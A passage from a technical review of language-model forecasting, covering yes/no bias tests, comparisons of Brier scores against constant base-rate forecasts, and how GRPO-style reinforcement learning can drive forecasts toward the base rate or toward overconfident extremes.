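In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) applied the reversed-question test to 16 newer models. They wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, projects, businesses, health and similar matters, and asked for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure in each. The two should add up to 100%. The table shows the average sums for some of the models alongside PaLM 2's result, which is only loosely comparable because Pratt and colleagues used real events and a different prompt.

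| Model | Average sum of the two probabilities |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | 116.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 113.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 110.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% |
| PaLM 2 (Pratt and colleagues) | 86% |

The sums were above 100% for 14 of the 16 models and below 100% for the two larger Claude models. When a scenario stated the probability, all the models repeated it correctly, so the discrepancy arises only when a model has to estimate the probability.

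The sum measures how readily a model gives a high probability to whatever the question describes, good or bad, which is the tendency that matters for yes/no questions. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a sum above 100% as optimism, but a consistent optimist who gives success 80% and failure 20% has a sum of exactly 100%. GPT-5.4-mini's average probabilities are several points above 50% for both success and failure. By this measure, most of the newer models lean towards "yes". If the lean affects both wordings equally, GPT-5.4's forecasts are about five points too high on average, and PaLM 2's were about seven points too low.

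The direction of the lean appears to come from the later stages of training, which turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after these stages. The sum fell in all five Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points, and rose in all four Llama models, by 15 to 41 points. Some of the raw models often failed to give a readable answer, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the two families clearly moved in opposite directions, which means a lean towards "no" is not a fixed property of language models.

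The scenarios have no outcomes, so this test cannot show whether a model's forecasts are too high or too low on real questions. That requires comparing the average forecast with the share of "yes" answers. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts on Nel's 300 questions averaged about 44%, and 40% of the questions resolved "yes". It erred in both directions, as events it put at about 5% happened 19% of the time and those it put at about 95% happened 70% of the time. The models in FutureSearch's test had average forecasts well above the share of "yes" answers.

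In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 models news summaries and 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. The models were fairly well calibrated on events they considered very unlikely but too confident about events they expected to happen, so they would have scored better by guessing lower. Qwen3-32B, for example, was nearly certain about events that happened only half the time.

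The results for the other four models in Nel's study are harder to interpret. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" and then give its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions, yet its accuracy and other published scores imply that it answered "yes" to only about 70 of them. It probably gave its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, and the other three models show signs of the same error. The answer format may therefore partly explain why Nel found that only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the constant forecast.

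In Nel's set, 40% of the questions resolved "yes". All five models answered "yes" less often than that, with estimated shares from 23% to 37%. This is not necessarily a bias, because a forecaster who has to pick a side and knows only the base rate should answer "no" every time. That forecaster would be right 60% of the time, while the models were right 64% to 69% of the time.

Two studies of yes/no questions other than forecasts found different biases in language models. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked several models survey-style questions about legal texts. In English, they leaned towards answering "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no".

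Reluctance to give extreme probabilities can also look like a lean towards "no". *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares models with prediction markets on outcomes that did occur. Where the market was almost certain, the models gave lower probabilities, even though they had seen the market's prices. A forecaster who avoids extremes would also give higher probabilities than the market to events that almost certainly won't happen. A comparison limited to "yes" outcomes leaves those events out, so it can't distinguish this caution from a lean towards "no".

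### Checks that expose the problem

Developers can ask the reversed questions before any event has resolved, and the test needs only one more forecast per question. A model that answers 10% to everything fails because its forecasts for an event and its opposite add up to 20% instead of 100%. But a forecaster who knows the base rate and understands the wording would pass by giving 10% to every event and 90% to every opposite, without knowing anything about the individual events.

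Scores split by outcome show where a good average comes from. A forecaster that does better on both "yes" and "no" questions leads at any base rate, provided that its scores on each kind stay the same. When one forecaster leads on "yes" questions and another on "no" questions, as with PaLM 2 and the market, the order depends on the mix. Averaging the two scores does not settle which forecaster knows more, as the invented set of 1,000 questions from the first section shows:

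| Forecaster | On "yes" questions | On "no" questions | Brier score | Class-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Every true chance | 0.518 | 0.018 | 0.0675 | 0.268 |

The class-weighted score ranks always answering 50% ahead of the forecaster who knows every true probability. It favours higher probabilities whenever "yes" answers are rare, so it is not a proper scoring rule for the original questions. This problem is more serious when the score is used as a training reward. In Pratt and colleagues' comparison, class weighting helped the market because its average forecast was higher, just as the ordinary score helped the model because its average was lower. AUC would be a fairer test of whose forecasts were more informative, because it measures only how well forecasts separate the two outcomes.

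The simplest check is to print the constant forecast beside every result. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, did this for six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. The models saw only the question, with no news or market prices. These are the scores on the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025:

| Model | Brier score | Constant forecast | Improvement |
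|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.234 | 0.216 | −0.018 |

All six models beat the score of 0.25 that always answering 50% would get. But Qwen2.5-7B did worse than a constant forecast of the questions' base rate, and Qwen2.5-32B's small lead over that forecast was not statistically significant. Even for Claude Opus 4.1, the constant forecast would achieve about half of the model's improvement on 0.25. The constant forecast has the advantage of using the base rate of the same questions it is scored on, but a slightly wrong base rate would hardly change its score.

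The Claude models could be ahead partly because they saw some of the outcomes in training. Three of the four have training data that runs past the start of the test period, by about six months for Sonnet 4.6. But the exception, Opus 4.1, had the best score of all six models, so knowledge of outcomes cannot explain the whole lead.

The same kind of result is easy to overrate when it isn't compared with a constant forecast. Lu takes 0.25 as the score for random guessing and concludes that every model except GPT-4o-mini did better than random. If about 30% of those questions resolved "yes", the share that FutureSearch reports for Metaculus, a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21. Qwen3-32B, at 0.207, would have done about as well as that forecast, while OpenAI's o3, at 0.135, would still have done much better.

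Comparison with a constant forecast also helps to catch misleading summaries. Lu reports that expert forecasters did far better than o3, with a Brier score of 0.0225 against o3's 0.135. But the experts' figure is a median, apparently the score on their middle question, while o3's is an average over all questions. The experts' average was 0.157, on a smaller selection of the questions. A median largely ignores the minority of questions on which a forecaster does badly, and in a skewed set those are often the ones that resolve "yes". Always answering 15% also gives a median score of 0.15² = 0.0225 on any set where most answers are "no".

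## Why can reinforcement learning learn the base rate and little else?

The easy gain from a constant forecast affects what a model learns in training as well as how it ranks. The effect is easiest to follow in GRPO, a training method that DeepSeek devised for mathematics and programming problems. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of a hard problem on which a model writes 31 wrong solutions and one right one. Training then makes reasoning like that in the right solution much more likely. On a forecasting question, no answer stands out so clearly, because every forecast between 0% and 100% earns part of the reward, and which one earns the most depends on how the event turned out.

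### One question, four rollouts

Suppose a model answers the same question four times, and its rollouts end with forecasts of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. GRPO then takes these steps:

1. The program gives each rollout a reward of −(p − y)².
2. It subtracts the average reward of the group. The result is called the advantage.
3. In the original version, it also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how far apart they are.
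4. Training adjusts the model so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The table shows the results for both possible outcomes.

| Forecast | Reward if "no" | Advantage | After division | Reward if "yes" | Advantage | After division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.01 | +0.065 | +1.14 | −0.81 | −0.235 | −1.40 |
| 20% | −0.04 | +0.035 | +0.62 | −0.64 | −0.065 | −0.39 |
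| 30% | −0.09 | −0.015 | −0.26 | −0.49 | +0.085 | +0.51 |
| 40% | −0.16 | −0.085 | −1.50 | −0.36 | +0.215 | +1.28 |

The advantage applies to every word of a rollout. If the answer is "no", all the reasoning that led to 10% becomes more likely, whether it was sound or not.

Subtracting the average does not change which forecast is best. If the event has a true chance of 10%, the 10% forecast has an average advantage of 0.9 × 0.065 − 0.1 × 0.235 = 0.035, the highest of the four. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) prove in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this step only multiplies the expected advantages by a constant, which is 3/4 for a group of four. The division in step 3 is different, as explained later in this section.

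### Where the reward lies

In the first section's set of 1,000 questions, 900 events have a 5% chance and 100 have a 55% chance. Learning the base rate provides about 88% of the attainable gain in reward. Distinguishing the two groups of events provides the remaining 12%, a gain of 0.0225.

This share depends on the base rate b. Moving every forecast from 50% to the base rate gains 0.25 − b(1 − b), which equals (0.5 − b)². In a balanced set, the base rate would supply none of the gain. If the base rate were 29%, as in several of the real sets, and the other 0.0225 stayed the same, it would supply 66%.

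An experiment by Ye and colleagues gives a rough idea of the division. They trained the model GLM-4.5-Air to search for news and forecast events, many with more than two possible outcomes. They then gave the original and trained models the same articles, without search. The trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06, on a scale that runs from 0 to 2 for such questions. With no articles at all, it was still better by 0.035. So more than half of the improvement in turning evidence into probabilities did not require any news about the event. Some of that could still be knowledge of the particular event, because both models could read the question and remember related facts.

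### Why the base rate comes first

Suppose a model's forecasts all lie near some value m, and each event has a true chance r of happening. As the forecasts rise, the expected reward changes at a rate of 2(r − m). At a forecast of 50% and a base rate of 10%, the rate is −0.8, so lowering the forecasts quickly raises the expected reward. But training uses each question's outcome, not r. The rate is −2m after a "no" and 2(1 − m) after a "yes", so it varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 2√(r(1 − r)).

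The next table compares the average signal with this noise. The last column gives the number of relevant questions needed for the average signal to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real effect from chance.

| What there is to learn | Average signal | Noise per question | Relevant questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower all forecasts from 50% | 0.8 | 0.60 | 3 |
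| Raise the 100 likelier events from 10% | 0.9 | 0.99 | 5 |
| Lower the other 900 events from 10% | 0.1 | 0.44 | 76 |
| A clue that raises the chance from 10% to 20% | 0.2 | 0.80 | 64 |

Every question is relevant to the first lesson, and nine in ten favour the same downward shift. Only one question in ten is relevant to the second lesson, so the model needs about 50 questions in all to learn it. This is still quick, but only because the example assumes that the model already recognises the 100 likelier events as one type. If the model cannot tell the two types apart, the strong upward signal from the 100 questions and the weak downward signal from the other 900 cancel exactly when its forecast is 10%.

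Real evidence is more like the last row. If the clue appears in one question in 100, training needs about 6,400 questions to learn from it, and doing so improves the average Brier score by only 0.0001. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of American presidential elections, which come only every four years, each in a different context. Even an expert cannot know the true probability early in the campaign.

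Levy tested how much noisy outcomes weaken learning by training the small model Qwen 2.5 1.5B in three ways on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first version earned more reward the closer it came to the right number. For the second, a random draw replaced each answer, so that an answer of 30 became 100 with 30% probability and 0 otherwise. This imitates a forecasting question, where only the outcome is known. The third version earned a reward only for using the required format.

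After 512 problems, the model trained on exact answers was right about 75% of the time, and the one trained only on format about 67.5%. Training on random draws gave about 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. The random draws brought no visible benefit at this scale, but the shortfall of 2.5 points against format-only training is too small to establish Levy's conclusion that the noise was actively harmful. The experiment also used the original version of GRPO, with the division, which Levy later regretted. The model might have learned more without it.

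Neural networks also learn a constant answer first when they train on correct answers instead of rewards. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) trained networks to sort items into a hierarchy of categories. The networks first gave every item nearly the same answer, close to the average of all the correct ones, and only later began to tell the items apart. Rubruck and colleagues proved that this early stage must occur in a simple class of networks with a bias term, a learned number that the network adds whatever the input. They also observed it in image classifiers and in people who practised the task over three days. The networks went on to learn the task, but they trained on correct answers that had no noise, which makes moving past the constant answer much easier than it is in forecasting.

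### When the rollouts agree

A model that has reached the base rate could still learn finer distinctions, but by then its rollouts often resemble each other. The reward encourages this, because random variation between rollouts worsens the expected Brier score by the square of its standard deviation. The four forecasts from 10% to 40% have a standard deviation of 11 points, so their expected score is 0.0125 worse than if the model answered 25% every time. The model can gain this amount by making its forecasts more uniform, without learning anything about the event.

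The advantages shrink as the forecasts converge. For forecasts of 9%, 10%, 11% and 12% on a question that resolves "no", the largest advantage is about 0.003 in size, compared with 0.085 for the first group. If all four rollouts give 10%, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the model.

As the rollouts become more alike, learning slows faster than the advantages shrink. If each update changes the probability of a rollout in proportion to its advantage, the average forecast moves by an amount proportional to 2(r − m)s², where s is the standard deviation of the forecasts. Halving s therefore cuts the movement to a quarter.

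Training also cannot reinforce reasoning that the model never produces. If a model almost always answers 10% and considers the evidence specific to a question in only one rollout in 100, a group of four rollouts, the size Turtel and colleagues used in their Polymarket experiment, will include such a rollout about 4% of the time. A group of 16, the size Ye and colleagues used, will include one about 15% of the time.

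Even when such a rollout occurs, its partial knowledge may score worse than forecasting the base rate. Raising forecasts from the base rate by an amount d improves the average score only if those events happen more often than the base rate by more than d/2. In the 1,000-question example, raising forecasts from 10% to 40% helps only if those events happen more than 25% of the time. For that, at least 40% of the raised forecasts must be for the 100 likelier events, compared with 10% by chance. Raising forecasts to 20% helps if at least 20% of them are for the likelier events, so small adjustments succeed more easily than large ones.

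### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing the shrinking advantages by the standard deviation brings them back to roughly the same size for every question, but it also discards the information about how wrong a forecast was.

If the forecasts cluster around 10%, their rewards differ nine times as much after a "yes" as after a "no", because the slopes are 2 × 0.9 and 2 × 0.1. When the true chance is also 10%, "no" comes nine times as often, so without the division the two effects balance and the forecasts stay at 10%. The division gives both outcomes equal weight, so there are nine downward adjustments for every upward adjustment of the same size, and the forecasts keep falling.

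The next table shows the average advantages for four forecasts around 10% when the true chance is 10%.

| Forecast | Mean subtracted only | Also divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | −0.0016 | +0.89 |
| 8% | +0.0016 | +0.51 |
| 12% | +0.0016 | −0.19 |
| 16% | −0.0016 | −1.21 |

The forecasts nearest to 10% do best without the division, but the lowest forecast does best with it. When the forecasts lie close together, the average effect after division is proportional to 2r − 1, where r is the true chance, so it is negative whenever r is below 50%. This effect doesn't depend on the current forecast, so the forecasts keep falling until they reach 0%.

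Ye and colleagues derive the forecast that training with large groups favours at each moment. For yes/no questions and closely spaced forecasts, the odds of the favoured forecast are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current forecast. If the true chance is 10%, the true odds are 1 to 9. When the current forecasts are near 50%, with odds of 1 to 1, training favours the correct 10%. Once they reach 10%, it favours odds of 1 to 81, or 1.2%, and then about 0.1%. The forecasts therefore fall to the base rate first and then past it. The favoured forecast is not always more extreme than the current one, since with the same true chance and current forecasts near 90%, training favours 50%.

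A model that can tell the likelier events from the others will push its forecasts to 0% and 100%. In the 1,000-question example, it would end up giving 0% to the 900 unlikely events and 100% to the rest, for a Brier score of 0.09. Always answering 10% gets the same score, so the division would cancel the whole benefit of knowing which events are likelier. The damage is hard to see in a model that cannot tell the events apart, because always answering 0% scores 0.10, only slightly worse than 0.09.

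Bereket and Leskovec tested the effect with a logarithmic reward, first on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own randomly chosen share of "yes" answers, and a minimal model learned which probability from 1% to 99% to give for each. They compared GRPO, with and without the division, to RLOO and PPO, which do not divide. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others, and PPO compares it with a learned estimate of the expected reward.

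In a second experiment, they trained the language model Qwen3-4B on results from real gene-silencing experiments. The model had to give the probability that reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a certain pattern of activity in other genes.

| Method | Calibration error, artificial | AUC, artificial | Calibration error, genes | AUC, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
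| GRPO with division | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

With the division, the forecasts in the artificial test went to 1% for every category with a true rate below 50%, and to 99% for every category above it. The calibration error is about what these forecasts would produce, since rates spread evenly between 0% and 50% average 25%, which is 24 points above the 1% forecast. Accuracy, which ignores how extreme a forecast is, hardly changed in either experiment.

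Neither experiment used a skewed set. Strong effects are rare in the gene data, but Bereket and Leskovec selected equal numbers of positive and negative cases. The artificial test still supports the prediction for skewed sets, since every category with mostly "no" answers ended at the lowest forecast. Bereket and Leskovec also calculated that the squared-error reward has the same bias, but did not train a model with it.

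Ye and colleagues tested this on questions about real events. They trained GLM-4.5-Air with the Brier score and with the logarithmic score, each with and without the division. Under both rewards, the division made the probabilities worse without significantly changing how often the outcome rated most likely was correct. The probabilities were worse mostly because they were less well calibrated, and the forecasts became too extreme. Turtel and colleagues found a similar difference on Polymarket questions. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale, compared with 7.9% without it.

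These experiments are good evidence that the division causes excessive confidence. It cannot explain why a model would stop at the base rate, because it pushes forecasts beyond that rate. Stopping there must have another cause, such as weak evidence or too little variation between rollouts.

### Reward without sound reasoning

Lee and colleagues describe a related difficulty, which they call the simple reward structure problem. In mathematics and programming, a model can hardly reach a correct answer without sound intermediate steps. But in forecasting, a model that lowers its forecast from 20% to 3% gets a higher reward whenever the answer is "no", even if it had no reason to lower it. They expect this to reduce the incentive to search for evidence and reason about it.

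GRPO cannot correct this within a group. A rollout that reaches 8% by weighing ten news reports gets the same advantage as one that reaches 8% by merely noting that such events are rare. Lee and colleagues propose extra rewards for good reasoning, judged by another model, or for accurate forecasts on related questions. Their paper does not test these rewards.

The argument has an important limit, because a proper score penalizes unfounded confidence on average. If the true chance is 20%, lowering the forecast to 3% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.17² ≈ 0.029, since the loss on the occasional "yes" outweighs the gains on all the "no" answers. But the penalty for unfounded confidence in "no" is small when the set is skewed toward "no". With a base rate of 10%, always answering 0% scores only 0.01 worse than the best constant forecast, compared with 0.25 worse in a balanced set.

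The protection also fails if the model trains on the same questions repeatedly. It can then memorise the outcomes instead of learning a general skill, and earn the full reward every time by forecasting 0% or 100%. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once because repeated passes led to severe overfitting of this kind.

Market prices in ForecastBench suggest that forecasts near 0% or 100% are correct for many questions. Lee and colleagues, however, treat such forecasts as a likely sign that the model is not searching and reasoning properly. To tell whether the confidence is unfounded, developers need to compare these forecasts with the outcomes of new questions.

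### When a constant forecast should not win

The base rate is the best forecast only for a model that cannot extract any information about individual events. If the model can identify a group of questions that resolve "yes" slightly more often than the rest, raising its forecast on that group by a small enough amount increases the expected reward, so the constant forecast is no longer a stable end point of training.

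Ye and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Maximising the expected score is the same as minimising the sum of the information gap and the reporting gap, defined in the first section. If the evidence is in the prompt and the model still answers 10% to every question, its shortfall is a reporting gap, and a proper score rewards closing it. The proof concerns the best possible result, which training on a limited number of questions may not reach.

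Better evidence increases the reward for telling events apart. In the 1,000-question example, suppose later news changes the chances to 1% for the 900 events and 91% for the other 100. The base rate is still 10%, but learning to distinguish the events gains up to 0.0729 instead of 0.0225, so the base rate's share of the attainable gain falls from 88% to 69%. The signal is also clearer, because outcomes contradict the evidence less often.

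A language model can start forecasting training with some ability to recognise likely events. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, already beat a constant forecast before this training. Such a model already has much of the gain from the base rate, and training would have to destroy existing knowledge to reduce it to a constant forecast.

More questions help because the noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of questions. A clue half as strong therefore takes about four times as many questions to learn. Extra questions help less when they share an outcome, such as 100 questions about the same conclave, or when none of them contains the clue.

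Developers can also keep the rollouts varied by sampling more per question or by adding an entropy bonus, a small reward for less predictable answers. Turtel and colleagues used such a bonus, while Ye and colleagues used none but sampled four times as many rollouts. Variation helps only if some of it depends on the evidence. If the model reads the same facts each time and adds a random number to its forecast, the rollouts differ, but the model can learn only a better average forecast from them.

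## Have trained forecasting models collapsed in practice?

Of four studies that trained language models on the outcomes of real events, only Levy's Oxford thesis reports a collapse to a constant forecast, with the models ending up answering 50% to every question. Training improved the Brier scores in the other three studies, but part of such a gain can come from moving the average forecast closer to the share of questions that resolve yes, which a constant forecast could also match. The table compares the scores with those of a trivial forecast.

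| Study | Model | Questions | Share of "yes" in the test | Before training | After training | Trivial forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | Qwen 2.5, several sizes | Manifold and Metaculus | Not stated | Not stated | 0.25 | 0.25 (always 50%) |
| Turtel and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Polymarket | Not stated | 0.215 | 0.190 | Unknown |
| Turtel and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | News events | 28.5% | 0.186 | 0.165 | 0.204 (always 28.5%) |
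| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | Polymarket events, mostly with several options | Not stated | 0.731 | 0.626 | 0.771 (equal chances) |

(The scores in the last row add up the squared errors for all the options of an event, so they run from 0 to 2.)

### Models that answered 50% to everything

In Levy's experiments, the models consistently settled on 50% for every question. The questions came from Manifold and Metaculus, had opened after the models' training data ended, and had since resolved. A model could look for evidence by requesting Wikipedia passages up to five times, and it received only versions from before the forecast date so that it couldn't see the outcome. The largest model had 14 billion parameters.

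Answering 50% is a different failure from answering the base rate. The thesis does not state the share of "yes" answers, and 50% is the best constant forecast only if that share is half. If it was 36%, as on Manifold, a constant forecast of 36% would have scored 0.230. If it was about 30%, as on Metaculus, the best constant forecast would have scored 0.21. In either case, the models would have failed to learn even the base rate, which is the easiest thing to learn from the outcomes.

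Levy's explanation is that final outcomes are probably too noisy for efficient training at this scale. Noise could plausibly explain a failure to learn to tell events apart, but it is a weak explanation for a failure to learn the base rate. If the forecasts start at 50% and the base rate is 30%, the average downward signal reaches twice its standard error after about 21 questions. With a base rate of 36%, it takes about 47. The thesis does not give the number of questions in these runs, but Levy's other experiments used 512.

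In a later note, Levy regrets having kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation and says that this weakens the outcome-based results. But the division does not explain why the models' forecasts stopped near 50%. It makes forecasts too extreme, and these were not extreme at all. When forecasts are close together near 50%, the division still favours the true chance, so on a skewed set it would have pushed the models away from 50%. Removing it might have helped in some other way.

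The models' rollouts may have converged on the same forecast too early. If every rollout on a question ends in 50%, no outcome can move the model towards the base rate. The models may also have used Wikipedia too poorly to gain much by departing from a constant forecast. Levy let them ask a larger model to read whole articles, but this did not change the result. The thesis does not show how the forecasts developed during training, so the cause remains unknown.

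### Training on market prices

Levy had more success after replacing outcomes with market prices. The questions were the 512 yes/no markets with the highest trading volume on Polymarket, each paired with a short news summary written by another AI system. The reward was the logarithmic score that a forecast would earn on average if the market price were the true chance. Higher scores are better, and Levy set a floor of −5. Levy showed the models each question once and used the last 128 as the test.

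| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | Not trained |
| Always 50% | −0.693 | Not trained |

All three trained Qwen models beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. But the untrained Qwen models did worse than always answering 50%, and for the smallest one, 78% of the gain from training came from catching up with that constant forecast. Always forecasting the average market price would have done better than always answering 50%. The thesis does not state this average. If it was 26%, close to the share of Polymarket questions that resolve "yes", forecasting it every time would have scored about −0.57 and also beaten Claude. This forecast would have matched the smallest trained model if the average price was about 14%, and the 3B model if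 it was about 9%. Such averages are possible if many of the markets each cover one candidate in a crowded contest.

One of Levy's examples shows that the trained models were not just repeating an average. A question asked whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would be broken by 11 July 2025. The summary in the prompt contained the wrong conclusion that the market must have resolved "yes", and a trained model followed it and answered 100%, while the market price was 0.6%. Levy also found that all three model sizes levelled off at about the same score after training, and suspects that the quality of the summaries held them back.

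Using market prices as targets removes the noise of single outcomes but not the easy gain from a constant forecast. Suppose that prices in the first section's set of 1,000 questions equal the true chances, and that the reward is the negative squared distance from the price. The average reward is then −0.1825 for always answering 50%, −0.0225 for always answering 10%, and 0 for matching every price. Moving from a constant 50% to a constant 10% still achieves 88% of the possible improvement, but a model can learn the remaining 12% from much clearer feedback than single outcomes give.

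Levy's two sets of runs differed in questions, evidence and tools as well as in their use of prices, so they do not show how much of the success came from using prices. Their scores are also not comparable, because one set was scored by distance from outcomes and the other by distance from prices. A model that matches the market well has learned to imitate other forecasters, including their errors.

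### Training on Polymarket outcomes

Turtel and colleagues trained a model on outcomes alone. It was as large as Levy's largest model, and it did not settle on forecasting 50%. It read news headlines from before the forecast date instead of searching for evidence. In a second round of experiments, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions to the original 10,000 from Polymarket. They tested on 1,265 later Polymarket questions.

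In the test, an answer without a readable probability received a Brier score of 0.25, the same as answering 50%. Using this rule in training, instead of the reward of −1, could have been risky, because a model that answered only 0% or 100% and was wrong more than a quarter of the time would have earned a higher reward by giving no readable probability.

Training did produce two kinds of failure, though neither was a constant forecast. With the division by the standard deviation, the model gave 0% to events that were merely unlikely, such as Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron. Without the division, some answers switched between English and Chinese or broke off in fragments. Turtel and colleagues therefore reduced the reward for answers with foreign-language passages, gibberish or missing explanations. They also limited the length of the text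 and added a rule for stopping training early. Lee and colleagues also suggest early stopping to prevent extreme forecasts. With these measures, 13.1% of forecasts on the larger set fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale.

The next table shows the test results. The best-scoring model used ReMax, which compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of dividing by the standard deviation. The model's forecasts combine seven answers to each question. Because the paper does not give the test set's base rate, the last column shows the range of base rates for which each score would beat every constant forecast.

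| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Beats every constant if the base rate is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 | 31.3% and 68.7% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 | 28.1% and 71.9% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 | 25.9% and 74.1% |
| ReMax, seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.062 | 25.5% and 74.5% |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 | 18.5% and 81.5% |

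If 26.2% of the test questions resolved "yes", the share for Polymarket as a whole, always answering 26.2% would have scored 0.193, better than the untrained model and o1 and practically the same as the two trained models. If the share was 35%, the best constant forecast would have scored 0.228, worse than all four models. Without the actual share, the scores therefore don't show whether the untrained model already beat the best constant forecast or whether training only brought it to about that level.

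Moving all the forecasts up or down by the same amount could explain at most about a third of the gain in Brier score. A model's average forecast cannot be further from the base rate than its calibration error, which was 0.089 before training, so such a shift could improve the score by at most 0.089² ≈ 0.008. The rest of the gain must have other sources. One may be better discrimination, but a model that knows little also improves its score when it pulls its forecasts closer together, which is a step towards a constant forecast. The paper does not report AUC, so readers cannot tell whether discrimination improved.

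Combining several answers also helps without training. In the comparison of scoring rules discussed below, taking the median of five answers improved the untrained GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.186 to 0.179. A ReMax model trained only on the 10,000 Polymarket questions scored 0.199 without combining answers.

Turtel and colleagues also simulated trading in which each model bet one share per question whenever it disagreed with the market price. The ReMax model made $52 on bets costing $433, compared with $39 for o1. Nearly all of the ReMax model's profit came from markets priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied.

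This may not show insight into individual events, because a constant forecast of 26% would also have bet "no" on each of these markets. If events priced at 50% happened only 38% of the time, those bets would have done just as well. The paper does not report how many of the model's bets were on "no" or what always betting "no" would have earned. Even the untrained model made a profit, so some of the prices may have been easy to beat.

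### Five scoring rules on the same questions

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues report both the base rate and AUC, which makes it easier to separate the sources of the gain. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions, with eight rollouts per question and no division by the standard deviation. The runs differed only in the reward, which was the Brier score, the logarithmic score, the spherical score, or one of two scores from the beta family. Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) gives the most weight to errors near 50%.

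A statistical model then split each improvement into three parts. Bias is the part due to a better average level, noise the part due to less random variation, and information the part due to variation that better tracks the outcomes. The table gives each part as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score, and a negative number means the forecasts got worse in that respect.

| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC | Bias | Noise | Information |
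|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.8% | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 6.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 6.4% | −0.4% | 2.2% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.7% | −1.6% | 3.7% |
| Untrained | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | | | |
| Always 28.5% | 0.204 | 0 | 0.5 | | | |

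None of the models collapsed, since all of them beat the best constant forecast and kept an AUC well above 0.5. But under every reward, the largest part of the improvement came from the average level of the forecasts, though for Beta(8,8) it was only barely the largest. The level accounts for about 58% of the estimated gain with the Brier reward and 78% with the spherical reward. Training also lowered the forecast probabilities. So the untrained model was evidently guessing too high for a set with 28.5% "yes" answers, and it mainly learned to guess lower.

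The calibration errors support this split without relying on the statistical model. The calibration error before training was 0.110, so a better level can explain at most 0.012 (57%) of the 0.021 gain with the Brier reward. At least 43% of the gain must have come from something else.

It is less certain how much of that came from better discrimination. Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and logarithmic runs three times each, and the average AUC was 0.740 for both, only 0.015 above the untrained model. Asking the untrained model five times and taking the median forecast raised its AUC slightly more, to 0.742, so reducing random variation alone can produce a gain of this size. However, the model from the original Brier run reached 0.771 when it also used medians, so training does seem to have improved discrimination somewhat.

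The Beta(8,8) result shows that a strictly proper score can be a poor reward on a skewed set. The model trained with Beta(8,8) had the worst Brier score of the trained models and learned the least about the average level. Beta(8,8) penalises a small error near 10% less than a thousandth as much as the same error near 50%, so training with it does little to correct low probabilities, even though most events in a skewed set are unlikely.

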